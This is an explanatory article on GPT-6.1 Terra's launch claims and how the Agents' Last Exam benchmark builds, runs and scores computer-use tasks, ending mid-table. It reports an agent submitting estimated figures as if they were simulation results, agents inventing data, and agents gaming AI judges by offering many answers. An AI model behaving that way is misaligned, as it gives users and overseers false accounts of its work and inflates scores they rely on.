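# GPT-6.1 Terra's results on Agents' Last Exam and other computer-use tests

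## GPT-6.1 Terra and what OpenAI reported

OpenAI released the large language model GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October 2026. It is a quick, fairly cheap model for ordinary computer work, such as reading the screen, clicking through applications, filling in forms and drafting text. Like OpenAI's other recent models, it takes in text and images and outputs text. In what is called computer use, the model writes requests to click or type, and a separate program carries them out on a real or virtual desktop.

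OpenAI's evidence for Terra's skill at computer use comes mainly from Agents' Last Exam (ALE), a benchmark of professional computer tasks contributed by practitioners. A group led by UC Berkeley published ALE in June 2026. OpenAI mentions two of the tasks in its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*. One is to turn architectural drawings into a 3D model. The other is to go through an animated film shot by shot and write a time-coded log for a restoration team.

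### Terra's place in OpenAI's range

OpenAI sells its models in tiers, and customers choose one based on the difficulty of the work and their budget. In July 2026 there were three tiers. On its *Models* page for developers, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the flagship for complex reasoning and coding, GPT-5.6 Terra as a balance of intelligence and cost, and GPT-5.6 Luna for large volumes of work where cost matters most. GPT-6.1 Terra succeeds GPT-5.6 Terra, which was still new. Vercel, a cloud company that gives developers access to many firms' models, began offering GPT-5.6 Terra on 9 July 2026.

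On 3 September OpenAI added GPT-6 Astra as a tier above Sol. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" and personally believed that the company had reached artificial general intelligence. Astra is OpenAI's top tier, so it is a strong claim that Terra matches it on any difficult task.

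OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, describes the range as it stood after Terra's release. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Astra for the most demanding reasoning, coding and professional work, and GPT-6.1 Sol for complex work at nearly Astra's level and a lower cost. GPT-6.1 Terra comes next, for visual reasoning, precise computer use and clear writing. GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest, is for high volumes of narrow tasks. The version numbers differ because OpenAI does not update every tier at once. Sol had a GPT-6 version before GPT-6.1, but Terra went from 5.6 to 6.1, so a comparison of the new Terra with the old one spans a change of generation. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November 2026, so the comparisons in Terra's launch post use the earlier versions.

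Subscribers can use Terra in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out jobs for a user in browsers and other companies' applications, and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents*, the model was available in both from the first day to users on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans. That list does not include the Free and Go plans, though their users had been able to choose GPT-5.6 Terra in both products. OpenAI states that the same subscription allowance covers more tasks with the new Terra than with the old one, and considerably more than with either Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

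Developers can also build Terra into their own software through OpenAI's API (application programming interface), a set of commands that lets one program use another. They pay by the amount of data the model handles. OpenAI also published the safety documentation, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the day of the release. A system card is a developer's report on its safety tests of a model.

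### How a model fills in a form

When a program has an API, other programs can send it data directly, without using the screen. Many dashboards, admin panels and form-heavy websites have no public API, so an agent has to look at the page and press the buttons. OpenAI gives this lack of APIs as the reason for computer use in *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026), a worked example for developers.

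A model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text or image data. A text token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and a screenshot becomes a batch of image tokens. OpenAI bills for use of the model by the token. A model cannot operate a computer by itself, so developers run it inside a program called a harness. The harness gives the model instructions and tools, carries out the actions it requests, and manages its context, which is the material given to the model at each step. The model and harness together make an agent, which can keep acting until the model marks the task as finished.

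Suppose an office worker asks an agent to add a supplier, Harlow Paper Ltd of Ireland, to a web form with a name box, a drop-down menu for the country and a Save button. (The firm and the form are invented, but the steps are the usual ones.) The harness sends the model the worker's request and a screenshot of the page. The model locates the name box in the image and sends back an instruction to click it. The harness clicks and sends a new screenshot. This one shows a cursor in the box, so the model sends an instruction to type the name. A third screenshot shows the name in place.

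The menu is harder. A click opens a long alphabetical list, but the visible part ends well before the letter I, so the model requests a scroll, receives a new screenshot, and requests a click on Ireland. If that click lands a few pixels too high, the menu selects Iraq and closes. The software shows no error because Iraq is a valid choice. The next screenshot shows the wrong name, so a model that reads it properly can reopen the menu and correct the mistake. If the model misses the mistake, it will press Save, see a confirmation message, and tell the worker that the job is done. The task requires both precise clicking and careful reading, and somebody has to check the record before relying on the agent's report of success.

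Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, describes the same continuous loop in its documentation of an earlier computer-use model. The model sends an action, and the developer's code executes it and returns a screenshot of the outcome. In OpenAI's integration guide, the computer tool can request a click, a double click, a scroll, typing, a key press, a drag, a pointer movement, a wait or a new screenshot. Anything else requires combining these actions. In the Daytona example, where an agent fills out a web form on a rented virtual desktop, OpenAI notes that the harness drives the desktop and the model never communicates with the desktop directly. This lets the developer add controls between the two. In an older version of its guide, *Computer use*, OpenAI advises developers to run the agent in an isolated browser or virtual machine, keep a person involved in high-impact actions,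 and treat anything that appears on a web page as untrusted.

Some harnesses give the model more than screenshots to work with. OpenAI offers developers one set of tools for working through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and another that lets the model read a page's text and use its controls and tabs. Other harnesses let the model write and run code that operates the browser or desktop. With tools like these, an agent might set the country to Ireland by name instead of clicking on it in a menu. The harness can therefore affect how well and how quickly the same model completes a task. OpenAI updated the Codex harness when it released Astra, and credited the two changes together with completing tasks 1.9 times faster than its existing GPT-5.6 Sol set-up on Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. Because both changed, that figure does not show how much of the gain came from the model.

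Each pass through the loop uses tokens. The model processes the request, the earlier steps and the newest screenshot, so the input grows as the job goes on. Much of that input was already processed in an earlier call, and OpenAI bills this cached input at a reduced rate. The developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra's cached rate as a tenth of the ordinary input price.

The user also controls how much the model reasons before it answers or acts, through a setting OpenAI calls reasoning effort. GPT-6.1 Terra has six levels: none, low, medium (the default), high, xhigh and max. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting. Higher effort uses more tokens and takes more time, and OpenAI recommends starting at medium and going up only if the improvement in quality is worth it. It also advises developers moving from GPT-5.6 Terra to compare the two models at the same effort. The same advice makes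 sense for reading benchmark results, because a model's score and cost depend on the effort setting.

### The claims in the launch post

OpenAI made four main comparisons between GPT-6.1 Terra and other models on ALE. One of those models was Claude Opus 5.5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

| Claim for GPT-6.1 Terra | Compared with | Terra's effort setting | Form of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
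| Scores 15 percentage points higher, at about one third of the cost | GPT-5.6 Terra | Medium | A difference in score and a ratio of costs |
| Performs on par, at one tenth of the price per token | GPT-6 Astra | None named for this claim; it follows directly on the medium-effort one | A verbal comparison and a ratio of prices |
| Costs about nine times less per task | Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | A ratio |
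| Completes tasks more than three times faster | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | — | A ratio |

OpenAI reports the gain over GPT-5.6 Terra in percentage points, without giving either model's score in the same sentence. A rise from 40% to 55%, for example, would be a gain of 15 percentage points. In that sentence, OpenAI specifies the medium setting only for GPT-6.1 Terra, so readers have to assume that GPT-5.6 Terra also ran at medium.

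The claim about Astra is the only one of the four for which OpenAI had already published a numerical score for the rival. Its September launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists ALE scores of 59.3% for Astra, 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.5% for Claude Opus 5. Each score is the model's highest at any effort setting, so Astra may score lower than 59.3% at medium. OpenAI also says in the post that it tests its models in its research environment or through the API, where the instructions and tools can differ from those in ChatGPT and change the output slightly. The September table has no entry for GPT-5.6 Terra, and it lists Claude Opus 5, an earlier model than the Opus 5.5 in GPT-6.1 Terra's launch post.

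These claims use both price per token and cost per task. The price per token is what OpenAI or Anthropic charges for a unit of data, whatever the model does with it. The cost per task is the total charge for one attempt at a task, which depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used. OpenAI describes Terra as over three times as token efficient as Opus 5.5, meaning that it needs less than a third of the tokens for a given task, and puts its price per token at one fourth of Opus 5.5's. The "one third of the cost" in the first row refers to cost per task. The "one tenth" in the second row refers only to price per token, and OpenAI does not say in that sentence what it cost to run either model on the benchmark.

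Press coverage led with another figure, half the price. Wheatley writes that the new model "costs around 50% less" and explains that the cut applies to the standard API rates. According to the launch post, those rates are 50% lower than the rates for both GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The half is therefore also a price per token, and it doesn't contradict the one third in the table.

The launch post also describes uses of Terra without tying them to benchmark results. OpenAI writes that Terra excels at drafting proposals, interpreting technical drawings, filling out forms and editing videos, and that the lower price makes it practical to automate high-volume work such as entering details from incoming invoices into accounting software. The invoice job is an example of what a developer might do at the new price, and OpenAI gives no success rate for it. The 15-point gain on ALE does not show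 how often Terra copies an invoice total correctly.

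## What an Agents' Last Exam task asks and how an agent attempts it

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) created Agents' Last Exam to test AI agents on tasks that would take an expert substantial time and end in a finished piece of work, such as a financial workbook, a 3D model or an edited video. Adding one supplier to a web form would be too small a task. AI systems had kept improving on existing tests without much visible effect on the economy, and the group thought this was largely because few tests measured long stretches of real professional work. They called the exam "last" in the hope that an agent able to pass it would be ready for sustained work in the profession concerned. More than 250 practitioners helped build the benchmark, and its funders included Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI.

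### From a finished project to a test

To decide which kinds of work to include, Sun and colleagues started from the US government's classification of occupations. They had a language model screen 1,016 entries for jobs whose main products a person can make at a computer. They then grouped the remaining jobs by type of work and added four newer fields that the official list lacks. This gave them 13 domains containing 55 subfields, including accounting, litigation support and quantum computing.

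The tasks come from practitioners, who submit completed projects that took them days or weeks. AI tools on the submission website help them describe the job, the files and software it needs, what the finished work should look like and how to judge it. Reviewers then give each proposal a verdict like those used at academic conferences, from "major revision" to "strong accept". Engineers prepare accepted proposals for agents by installing the software, writing the scoring code and doing a trial run, and they go back to the contributor if anything is missing. Finally, a committee of experts checks that the reference answer is correct, the scoring is neither too strict nor too lenient, and the instructions contain enough information to finish the job.

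A proposal can fail because it is too small. Sun and colleagues give the example of applying a colour filter in DaVinci Resolve, a video editor, which is a single edit. Moving a running cheetah from one video into another is acceptable because it requires tracking the animal, cutting it out of its background, placing it in the new scene and matching the colours. A proposal can also fail because nobody could check the result objectively. "Design an RPG game with monsters" has no right answer, but if the task is to rebuild a particular existing game, a program can compare the copy with the original.

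Sun and colleagues report that the benchmark has 960 workflows and 1,490 task instances. A workflow is a professional procedure, and an instance is one runnable case of it, with its own input and expected output. One manufacturing workflow has 18 instances, each for a different workpiece. In a chart of where the tasks came from, 960 is instead the number of instances that outside contributors submitted, and the project commissioned the other 530. The same chart shows that 323 of the 1,490 instances were still waiting for quality control, so 1,167 were finished. Some of the material is synthetic, such as the five homework submissions the agent grades in one public task.

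### Why most of the tasks are private

Only 150 instances, about a tenth of the total, are public. Sun and colleagues keep the others private because a public test loses its value over time. If the tasks and their solutions enter a model's training data, the model may score well from memory. A developer can also tune a system to the known tasks without making it better at other work. Sun and colleagues plan to move private tasks into the public set at intervals and retire old ones.

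Some material for the public tasks is also restricted. Berkeley RDI's *Agents Last Exam*, the data release from the UC Berkeley research centre behind the benchmark, lets anyone read the task descriptions and download the input files, but requires manual approval for access to the reference answers. This makes it harder for answers to leak, but developers can still practise on the public tasks.

The number of public tasks has changed slightly. Sun and colleagues mention both 150 and 152. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page, whose leaderboard includes models newer than those in the June paper, lists 147 out of more than 1,500 and gives a target of 5,000. Scores from different months may therefore come from slightly different sets of tasks.

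To see whether the public tasks are typical, Sun and colleagues ran one agent on the full pool, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in the company's own harness, Claude Code. For each group of fields, they compared its full-pass rate, the share of tasks on which it earned full credit, on the public tasks and on the full pool. The two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the agent was strong and weak in much the same fields on both. Its overall rate was higher on the full pool because the public set contains all of the hardest tier and the private pool has a larger share of easier tasks. A score on the public tasks therefore probably understates how an agent would do on the whole collection, though both findings come from a single agent.

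### The three tiers

An attempt at a task takes from tens of minutes to several hours, and running all the public tasks is expensive. Sun and colleagues divide them into three tiers so that developers can run the part that suits their purpose and budget.

The Near-Term tier has 67 tasks that the leading agents of June 2026 could partly complete. It is the cheapest way to compare agents or check whether a change to one has helped. The Full-Spectrum tier has 55 tasks, with at least one from every subfield, so it suits developers who want to measure the breadth of an agent's skills. The remaining 38 tasks form the Last-Exam tier, which shares its name with the benchmark. These are the hardest tasks, and in June most agents did not earn full credit on any of them. Sun and colleagues recommend saving this tier for occasional milestone tests.

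A task's field, not its difficulty, determines whether it belongs in Full-Spectrum, although agents did worse there than on Near-Term. The three tiers add up to 160 tasks, more than the number of public tasks. Sun and colleagues calculate their overall results over "distinct tasks", so a few tasks probably belong to two tiers.

Sometimes the only difference between tiers is the amount of work. In one Full-Spectrum task, the agent downloads 300 annual reports from a Chinese financial website and collects details of each company's core technical staff in a spreadsheet. The Last-Exam tier has the same task with 1,500 reports. Even if the agent writes a program to read them, the larger set has more odd layouts that the program could misread.

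### One run from start to finish

One Agents' Last Exam task comes from injection moulding, in which a machine forces molten plastic into a mould. Before making the mould, engineers simulate how the plastic will fill it, cool and warp. The agent has to run such a simulation in the program Moldex3D, using settings from a file, and report the resulting pressures, forces, times, volumes and weights.

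The agent works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in one of Google's data centres. Some tasks use Windows and others Linux, and tasks such as 3D rendering run on machines with a graphics processor. Before the agent begins, a script copies in the files and starts the necessary software, so every agent starts the task from the same point.

The machine has four folders:

| Folder | Contents in the moulding task | What the agent can do |
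|---|---|---|
| Input | The simulation project, the process settings and a blank results template | Read |
| Software | Moldex3D and the other programs it needs | Use |
| Output | Empty at the start; the finished work goes here | Write |
| Reference | The correct results | Nothing, because the folder is hidden |

The agent receives a description of the job and some details, such as where the files are. It then works in the same loop as the agent with the supplier form, but with more ways to act. Sun and colleagues add 14 desktop tools to each harness. These tools cover much the same actions as OpenAI's computer tool, and also let the model hold down a key or mouse button and look up the cursor's position. The harness's own tools let the model give typed commands to the operating system, write and run programs, edit files and, in many harnesses, search the web.

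An agent could combine the two in the moulding task. It might open the project and enter the pressures by clicking through Moldex3D's dialog boxes, then start the simulation. When the simulation finished, it could export the figures and use a short program to copy them into the results file.

Claude Opus 4.7, working in Claude Code, reached the right set-up screens and submitted a results file, but some of the figures were its own estimates rather than results from a completed simulation. Sun and colleagues conclude that the agent should have waited for the simulation's result files and read the numbers from them. A person who saw only the completed template might not notice that some figures were estimates.

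On long jobs, screenshots and command output also accumulate until they no longer fit in the model's context. The harness then clears old results, summarizes earlier parts of the record or, if necessary, cuts them off. If this removes a measurement from the first hour, the agent has to look it up again.

The run ends when the agent decides it has finished, or after five hours. At the limit, the harness stops the agent and the scoring code grades whatever is in the output folder. Of the runs that Sun and colleagues report, 3.8% reached the limit, and the share was 6.4% in the Last-Exam tier. Lack of time therefore explains few of the failures, even on the hardest tasks.

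### The architectural drawings and the animated film

OpenAI mentions its two example tasks in one sentence, without giving their names in the benchmark. The architectural one is almost certainly `2d_drawings_to_3d_building_model`, a public task in the hardest tier, Last-Exam. Sun and colleagues chart the tasks in that tier from highest average score to lowest, and this one is at the bottom. So in June, its average score across all the agents tested was the lowest in the tier, or tied for the lowest.

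Such a job is difficult because a set of architectural drawings usually shows the same building several times, in plans seen from above, views of the outside walls, and sections that cut through the inside. The agent has to work out which lines correspond across drawings, read the dimensions, and create walls, floors and openings in the right places. If it misreads the height of the ground floor, every storey above will be in the wrong place too. The job mostly tests reading drawings and reasoning about space, and precise clicking may matter little. Sun and colleagues use the same kind of job to illustrate their rule that a task should involve the software that professionals use. They say that an architect would typically choose SolidWorks or Rhino over AutoCAD. Rhino also accepts Python commands, so an agent that understood the drawings could build much of the model by writing code.

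OpenAI cites the task as an example from the benchmark and gives no separate score for it, so a higher average for Terra does not mean that Terra can produce a usable building model from drawings.

Sun and colleagues do not describe a task comparable to the film task in detail, and OpenAI gives only a one-line outline of the shot log. A shot is a continuous piece of film between two cuts. A shot log would normally have a row for each shot, with its start and end times and notes on the picture, so that a restorer can find the right frames quickly. OpenAI does not say whether the notes should cover damage to the film, the content of the scenes, or both.

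An agent could do this job almost without using the mouse. A program can find most cuts by comparing each frame with the next, and save a still from every shot for the model to look at. The program would probably make mistakes where one scene fades slowly into another, or where a flash of light looks like a cut. The agent would have to check those places itself, with the same care until the end of the film.

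### Scripts in place of the screen

Agents often used typed commands and scripts for work that the contributors had expected them to do on the screen. Sun and colleagues report that 34% of the public tasks list graphical software as the primary tool. Yet with most combinations of model and harness, only a small share of the agent's actions involved the desktop tools. Agents with no access to a graphical desktop can attempt 105 of the public tasks, all of which run on Linux.

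A script is often the sensible choice, such as when an agent has to download 1,500 annual reports. But an agent can also use a script to avoid the part of the job that matters. In one radiology task, the agent receives nine chest X-rays. On each one, two readers have drawn competing boxes around an area of collapsed lung, and the agent has to look at the image and choose the better box. Claude Opus 4.7 examined only a few of the images in detail. For the later ones, it relied on the boxes' coordinates and rules of thumb. It submitted all three required files and covered all nine cases, but its answers agreed only partly with the reference.

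Sun and colleagues attribute the habit to a lack of specialised knowledge, which leads an agent to improvise a script instead of using the intended program. That seems plausible for a program like Moldex3D, which few people outside the industry have opened. Models may also have more practice with code, which the group suggests as a reason agents do better in fields close to programming.

OpenAI presents ALE as its measure of Terra's "computer-use capabilities". This fits how Sun and colleagues use the term, since they count code, files and commands as computer use and object to limiting it to graphical interfaces. But a customer who wants Terra to fill in forms may have something narrower in mind. An agent can raise its ALE score by clicking more accurately, writing better programs, knowing more about moulding plastic, or remembering to save the second file that the instructions require.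 A gain of 15 percentage points could therefore in principle occur without any improvement in clicking.

### Why attempts fail

Sun and colleagues also looked into what went wrong in the failed tasks of one agent, again Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. They sorted the causes into three groups:

| Type of failure | Share | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 47% | Wrong strategy (30%); stopping early or leaving out required work (17%) |
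| Understanding | 31% | Gaps in knowledge of the field (25%); invented data or results (6%) |
| Execution | 22% | Wrong output format (10%); errors in code or calculation (8%); trouble with the graphical interface (4%) |

These figures exclude runs that ran out of time or computing resources. OpenAI's Codex wrote a report on each failed run, citing evidence for each statement, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, assigned the report to a category. To keep costs down, Codex worked from a log of the agent's interactions rather than the full transcript. The shares are best taken as rough estimates, particularly because the categories are hard to tell apart. For example, an agent that picks an unsuitable method may have planned badly or may not have known of a better one.

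The group concludes that the main bottleneck is domain knowledge rather than skill in carrying out the work. The figures support only part of this. Execution does account for the smallest share of failures. But the case for domain knowledge depends on adding together approach and understanding, which make up 78% of the failures, even though the instructions to GPT-4o defined a wrong strategy as one not due to ignorance of the field. Gaps in domain knowledge alone account for 25%. Even that may be too high, because GPT-4o counted a mistake as such a gap if an expert would have avoided it, and experts avoid plenty of ordinary mistakes too. Poor planning and unfinished work look at least as important. A user who isn't an expert could catch some of these failures, for instance by checking that every file they asked for is there.

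Opus 4.7 did most of its work with scripts, so it had few chances to click in the wrong place. The 4% for trouble with the graphical interface therefore doesn't show that it had almost mastered using the screen. Terra could have a different pattern of failures, especially if it uses the screen more.

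## How Agents' Last Exam turns finished work into a score

Each workflow has its own grading program, which examines the files in the output folder after the agent stops and returns a score from 0 (no credit) to 1 (full credit). Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 0.476 on the injection-moulding task, even though some of its figures were estimates.

For 88.5% of the workflows whose code Sun and colleagues have published, the benchmark copies the finished files off the virtual machine and grades them elsewhere. The other 11.5% need software that only the virtual machine has, such as a licensed engineering program, so the grader runs a script there and gets the result back. Sun and colleagues prefer to grade elsewhere because anyone with the saved files can then repeat the grading without running the agent again.

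Most graders first check that the reference files are in place and return 0 if any are missing. This stops a faulty set-up from inflating a score, but it can also make an agent lose marks it earned. A missing or malformed submission also scores 0, so refusals still count in the average.

### Seven kinds of comparison

Each task's author chooses how the grader compares the agent's work with the reference. Sun and colleagues list seven kinds of comparison, and most workflows use at least two of them.

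| Kind | What the grader checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | Whether a short answer is identical to the correct one | A secret text hidden in a program |
| Table fields | Whether each entry is close enough to the reference | Figures from a company's annual report |
| 3D geometry | How far the submitted surface lies from the correct one | A machined part |
| Appearance | Whether an image resembles a reference image | A rebuilt video game |
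| System state | What a system does when given a fixed series of inputs | An energy simulation of a building |
| Written report | Whether the text meets a list of criteria | A summary of research on a company's shares |
| Runnable program | Whether the program gives the right results on hidden tests | A program that cleans and converts data |

Scoring for the moulding task compares table fields, and each number has to be within 1% of the result from a completed simulation. If the correct pressure were 80 megapascals, for example, an answer of 80.7 would earn credit and 81 would not. An estimate from general knowledge of moulding would rarely be that close. The agent can still get limited credit for its project files when its main figures are weak.

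The chest X-ray task has a looser rule for positions and a stricter one for records. The agent must choose the right reader's box, and the area that box shares with the correct one must be at least half of the total area the two cover. Two squares of the same size would pass if one were shifted sideways by three tenths of its width (0.7 / 1.3 = 0.54), but would fail with a shift of four tenths (0.6 / 1.4 = 0.43). The agent's log and written impressions must match the reference exactly for each case. Opus 4.7, which had looked closely at only a few of the images, scored 0.333.

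### Required conditions and the machining example

A grader that makes several checks has to combine the results into one number. It can average the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, average the scores of several files, or take a weighted sum of scores for different qualities. The most common method is one Sun and colleagues call gate-and-score. The grader first checks one or more required conditions, called gates. If the work fails any of them, it scores 0. Otherwise the grader measures its quality.

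In one machining task, the agent uses the program PowerMill to plan the path of a cutting tool through a block of material. The grader simulates the cutting and checks whether the tool collides with anything or gouges the part. If it does neither, the grader compares the simulated part with the correct one at 10,000 points on the surface and applies this formula:

score = 0.70 × (share of the surface within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share within 2.0 mm)

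If 80% of the surface is within 0.3 mm of the correct position and 95% is within 2.0 mm, the score is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.845. Points within 0.3 mm count in both terms, so they get full credit. Points between 0.3 and 2.0 mm get three tenths, and points further out get nothing.

If the tool hits a clamp on its way to the last cut, the score is 0, even if the finished shape is just as accurate in the simulation. This makes sense for machining, because a collision can wreck the tool, the part or the machine. Sun and colleagues also use gates to stop an agent from earning credit for work that only looks close to the answer. The drawback is that an agent with one bad movement in an otherwise good program gets the same score as an agent that submitted nothing.

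### A zero and a partial score

Sun and colleagues describe five attempts by Opus 4.7 in detail, including two at video tasks. In the first video task, the agent had to remove the green screen from footage of a bird and place the bird over a sky so that the result matched a reference frame. It used the editing program DaVinci Resolve, exported a video, and scored 0.

The grader for this task samples frames from the video and checks that the bird is still intact. It also uses a vision model, an AI model that interprets images, to confirm that the agent removed the green screen rather than submitting the original clip. The rest of the score depends on how closely the outlines in the frames match the reference. Sun and colleagues don't say which check produced the zero. They attribute the failure to the agent's understanding of the images, saying it aimed for a plausible clip of a bird against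 the sky but did not preserve the reference's arrangement of bird and background.

In the animation task, the agent received a motionless 3D figure of a singer and a video of the movements to reproduce. It had to give the figure a skeleton with 19 named bones, animate it in Blender, and submit both the editable file and a preview video. Opus 4.7 supplied both files, and the figure moved, so it passed the gates. But its preview lasted about 4 seconds, compared with about 13.6 for the reference, and Opus 4.7 had reduced the movements to keep the figure's surface from distorting. A studio that needed the whole performance would have had to redo the animation. The submission scored 0.4285. This score combines checks on the motion, the skeleton and the agreement between the two files, so it doesn't measure what share of the animation was usable.

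An agent can do useful work on a task and still score zero. In one music task, the agent had to transcribe an orchestral recording for 27 instruments and submit printable sheet music, a MIDI file (a digital record of the notes) and a screenshot. It exported the MIDI file, but Sun and colleagues could not confirm that it had produced the other two, so the attempt scored 0 without the grader checking the notes. Pitch and rhythm would have made up 60% of the score if the set of files had been complete.

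### When a model acts as judge

Ordinary code can't check some things, such as whether a picture wraps properly around a 3D object, so the grader calls an AI model in 6.8% of the published workflows. Sun and colleagues counted these by searching the grading programs for the functions that call one. Snorkel AI, on its page about version 1 of Berkeley RDI's benchmark, describes the graders as deterministic and "not LLM-as-a-judge", meaning that the same file always gets the same score and no language model decides it. That description is true of most of the workflows, but not of those that call an AI model.

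Sun and colleagues avoid model judges where they can. A new version of a judge may grade differently from the old one and so change the ranking of agents whose work hasn't changed. A general question such as "does this look right?" is also a poor way to tell nearly correct work from correct work. Reviewers reject a task if the only way to grade it is to ask such a question.

When a task needs a judge, the task's author writes narrow yes-or-no questions for the judge to answer, based partly on mistakes seen in trial runs. For a task that involves rebuilding a game in RPG Maker XP, the judge checks a screenshot for an orange, sun-like circle in the top-left corner of the window, which identifies the program. The judge also checks whether the map has the same layout as the original and whether the player has the same status. Ordinary code then combines the answers. If the score is a simple average,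 three yes answers out of four give a score of 0.75.

Some questions are less clear than the one about the orange circle. In a task that reduces the detail of a 3D model, the judge decides whether the new version preserves the overall shape "well enough to pass". Two experts or two judges could disagree about that. The grader records which model and prompt it used, which lets others trace a disputed score but doesn't ensure that the answer is right. Some of the judge's questions are also gates, where one wrong answer can turn a good score into 0. Sun and colleagues report no error rate for their judges.

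Agents can exploit a judge as well. Mercor, a company that builds tests of professional work for AI, changed the judge in its APEX-Agents benchmark to give no credit for "scattergunning", which seems to mean offering many answers in the hope that one fits (Mercor, 2026). Narrow questions about a single image make this harder to do.

Judge error probably has little effect on the overall score. If a model judged 6.8% of tasks and wrongly gave 0 instead of full marks on one in ten of them, the mean score would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. Such errors could matter a great deal to a customer interested in 3D art, but they could hardly produce a 15-point gain across the whole benchmark.

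Graders written in ordinary code also make mistakes, but more consistently. If the reference answer is wrong or the tolerance is too tight, the grader will reject good work every time. Mercor held two rounds of expert review largely to make sure that each of its tasks had a single correct, well-specified answer, and a third to check that agents had a fair chance of finding that answer in the files. The committee that approves tasks for Agents' Last Exam looks for the same kinds of problem.

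### Full-pass rate and mean score

Two common measures summarize the task scores. The full-pass rate counts only tasks with full credit, so a machining score of 0.845 adds nothing to it. The mean score averages all the task scores, so the same attempt counts as 0.845 of a full pass.

The two can differ widely for the same set of runs. In the June 2026 paper, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.5 had the highest overall full-pass rate, at 24.0%. Newer models have since done better, but Sun and colleagues give both measures for each tier, which makes the result a useful example:

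| Tier | Tasks | Full-pass rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

Weighted by the number of tasks in each tier, the mean scores average about 42%, which is approximate because the tiers seem to overlap. Fully passed tasks contribute 24 of those 42 points. Partial credit contributes the other 18, which works out to an average score of about 24% on the 76% of tasks that the agent did not fully pass. The agent finished about a quarter of the tasks and usually earned little on the rest, so the 42% is neither its completion rate nor its typical score on a task.

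The choice of measure can also change the ranking. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* ranked Codex first by full-pass rate. ALE-Claw, a simplified harness that Sun and colleagues built and ran with the same model, had the highest mean score, 45.8%, but fully passed only 23.0% of the tasks.

The full-pass rate is the better guide for someone who wants to hand over a job and use the result without repairs. It is less useful for comparing agents on very hard tasks. Neither Codex with GPT-5.5 nor Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro fully passed any of the Last-Exam tasks, but their mean scores on those tasks were 11.2% and 0.9%.

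### Which measure OpenAI uses

When OpenAI announces the 15-point gain in its launch post, it doesn't say which measure, set of tasks or version of the benchmark it used. The version matters because there is now a version 1.1, with 122 public tasks. According to LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, a chart in the launch post is labeled "Agents' Last Exam v1" and gives GPT-6.1 Terra scores from 0.559 to 0.600, depending on reasoning effort. If that is correct, the results are from the original version.

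The measure is very likely the mean score, judging by OpenAI's earlier figures. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, it said Sol scored 53.6, which was 13.1 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That puts Fable 5 at 40.5, which matches its mean score of 40.5% in the June paper rather than its full-pass rate of 22.0%.

The figures that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September follow the same pattern. Here they are beside the archived version 1 leaderboard for Berkeley RDI's benchmark:

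| Model | OpenAI's figure | Leaderboard full-pass rate | Leaderboard mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% | 34.2% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 32.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.6% | 30.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.7% | 25.7% | 48.7% |

Three of the four figures match the mean score exactly, and the one for Opus 5 is close. All four are far from the full-pass rate. OpenAI doesn't label the measure in its September table either, although it does give the version, the task subset and the words "partial score" for OSWorld 2.0, another benchmark in the table.

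The gain therefore doesn't necessarily mean 15 more finished jobs in every 100. The mean would rise by the same amount if 15 tasks in every 100 went from 0 to full credit and the rest stayed the same, or if every task went from 0.40 to 0.55 and Terra finished no extra jobs. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and only the full-pass rates for both models, from the same runs, would show where.

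A reader also can't assume the same gain on version 1.1, because scores don't change by a fixed number of points between versions. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Astra has a mean score of 73.1%, almost 14 points higher than on version 1. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 53.6% to 48.4%, so the gap between the two models grew from about 6 points to about 25. Different effort settings may explain some of this, since the newer leaderboard lists Sol at max and the older one gives no setting for it.

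Comparisons with other companies' scores need the same care. According to LLM Reference, Google DeepMind reported a full-pass rate of 39.5% for its Gemini 4 Argon model in October, then a mean score of 75.8% on version 1.1 in a model card the site retrieved in November. LLM Reference ranks the full-pass rate and the mean score in one list, with Terra's 60.0% between them.

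## The 15-point gain and the comparison with GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6.1 Terra scored 57.6% on Agents' Last Exam at medium effort. If it beat GPT-5.6 Terra by 15 percentage points, the older model scored about 42.6%. But the two published scores for GPT-5.6 Terra are well above that. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's launch post, reports 50.4%, and the archived version 1 leaderboard for Berkeley RDI's benchmark lists 50.7%. All of these are almost certainly mean scores, which include partial credit. The mismatch is most likely due to a difference in reasoning effort.

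### What GPT-5.6 Terra must have scored

LLM Reference lists the values in OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-6.1 Terra at five of its six effort settings. Here they are with the lead each would give over the July score for GPT-5.6 Terra:

| Effort | GPT-6.1 Terra | Lead over 50.4% |
|---|---|---|
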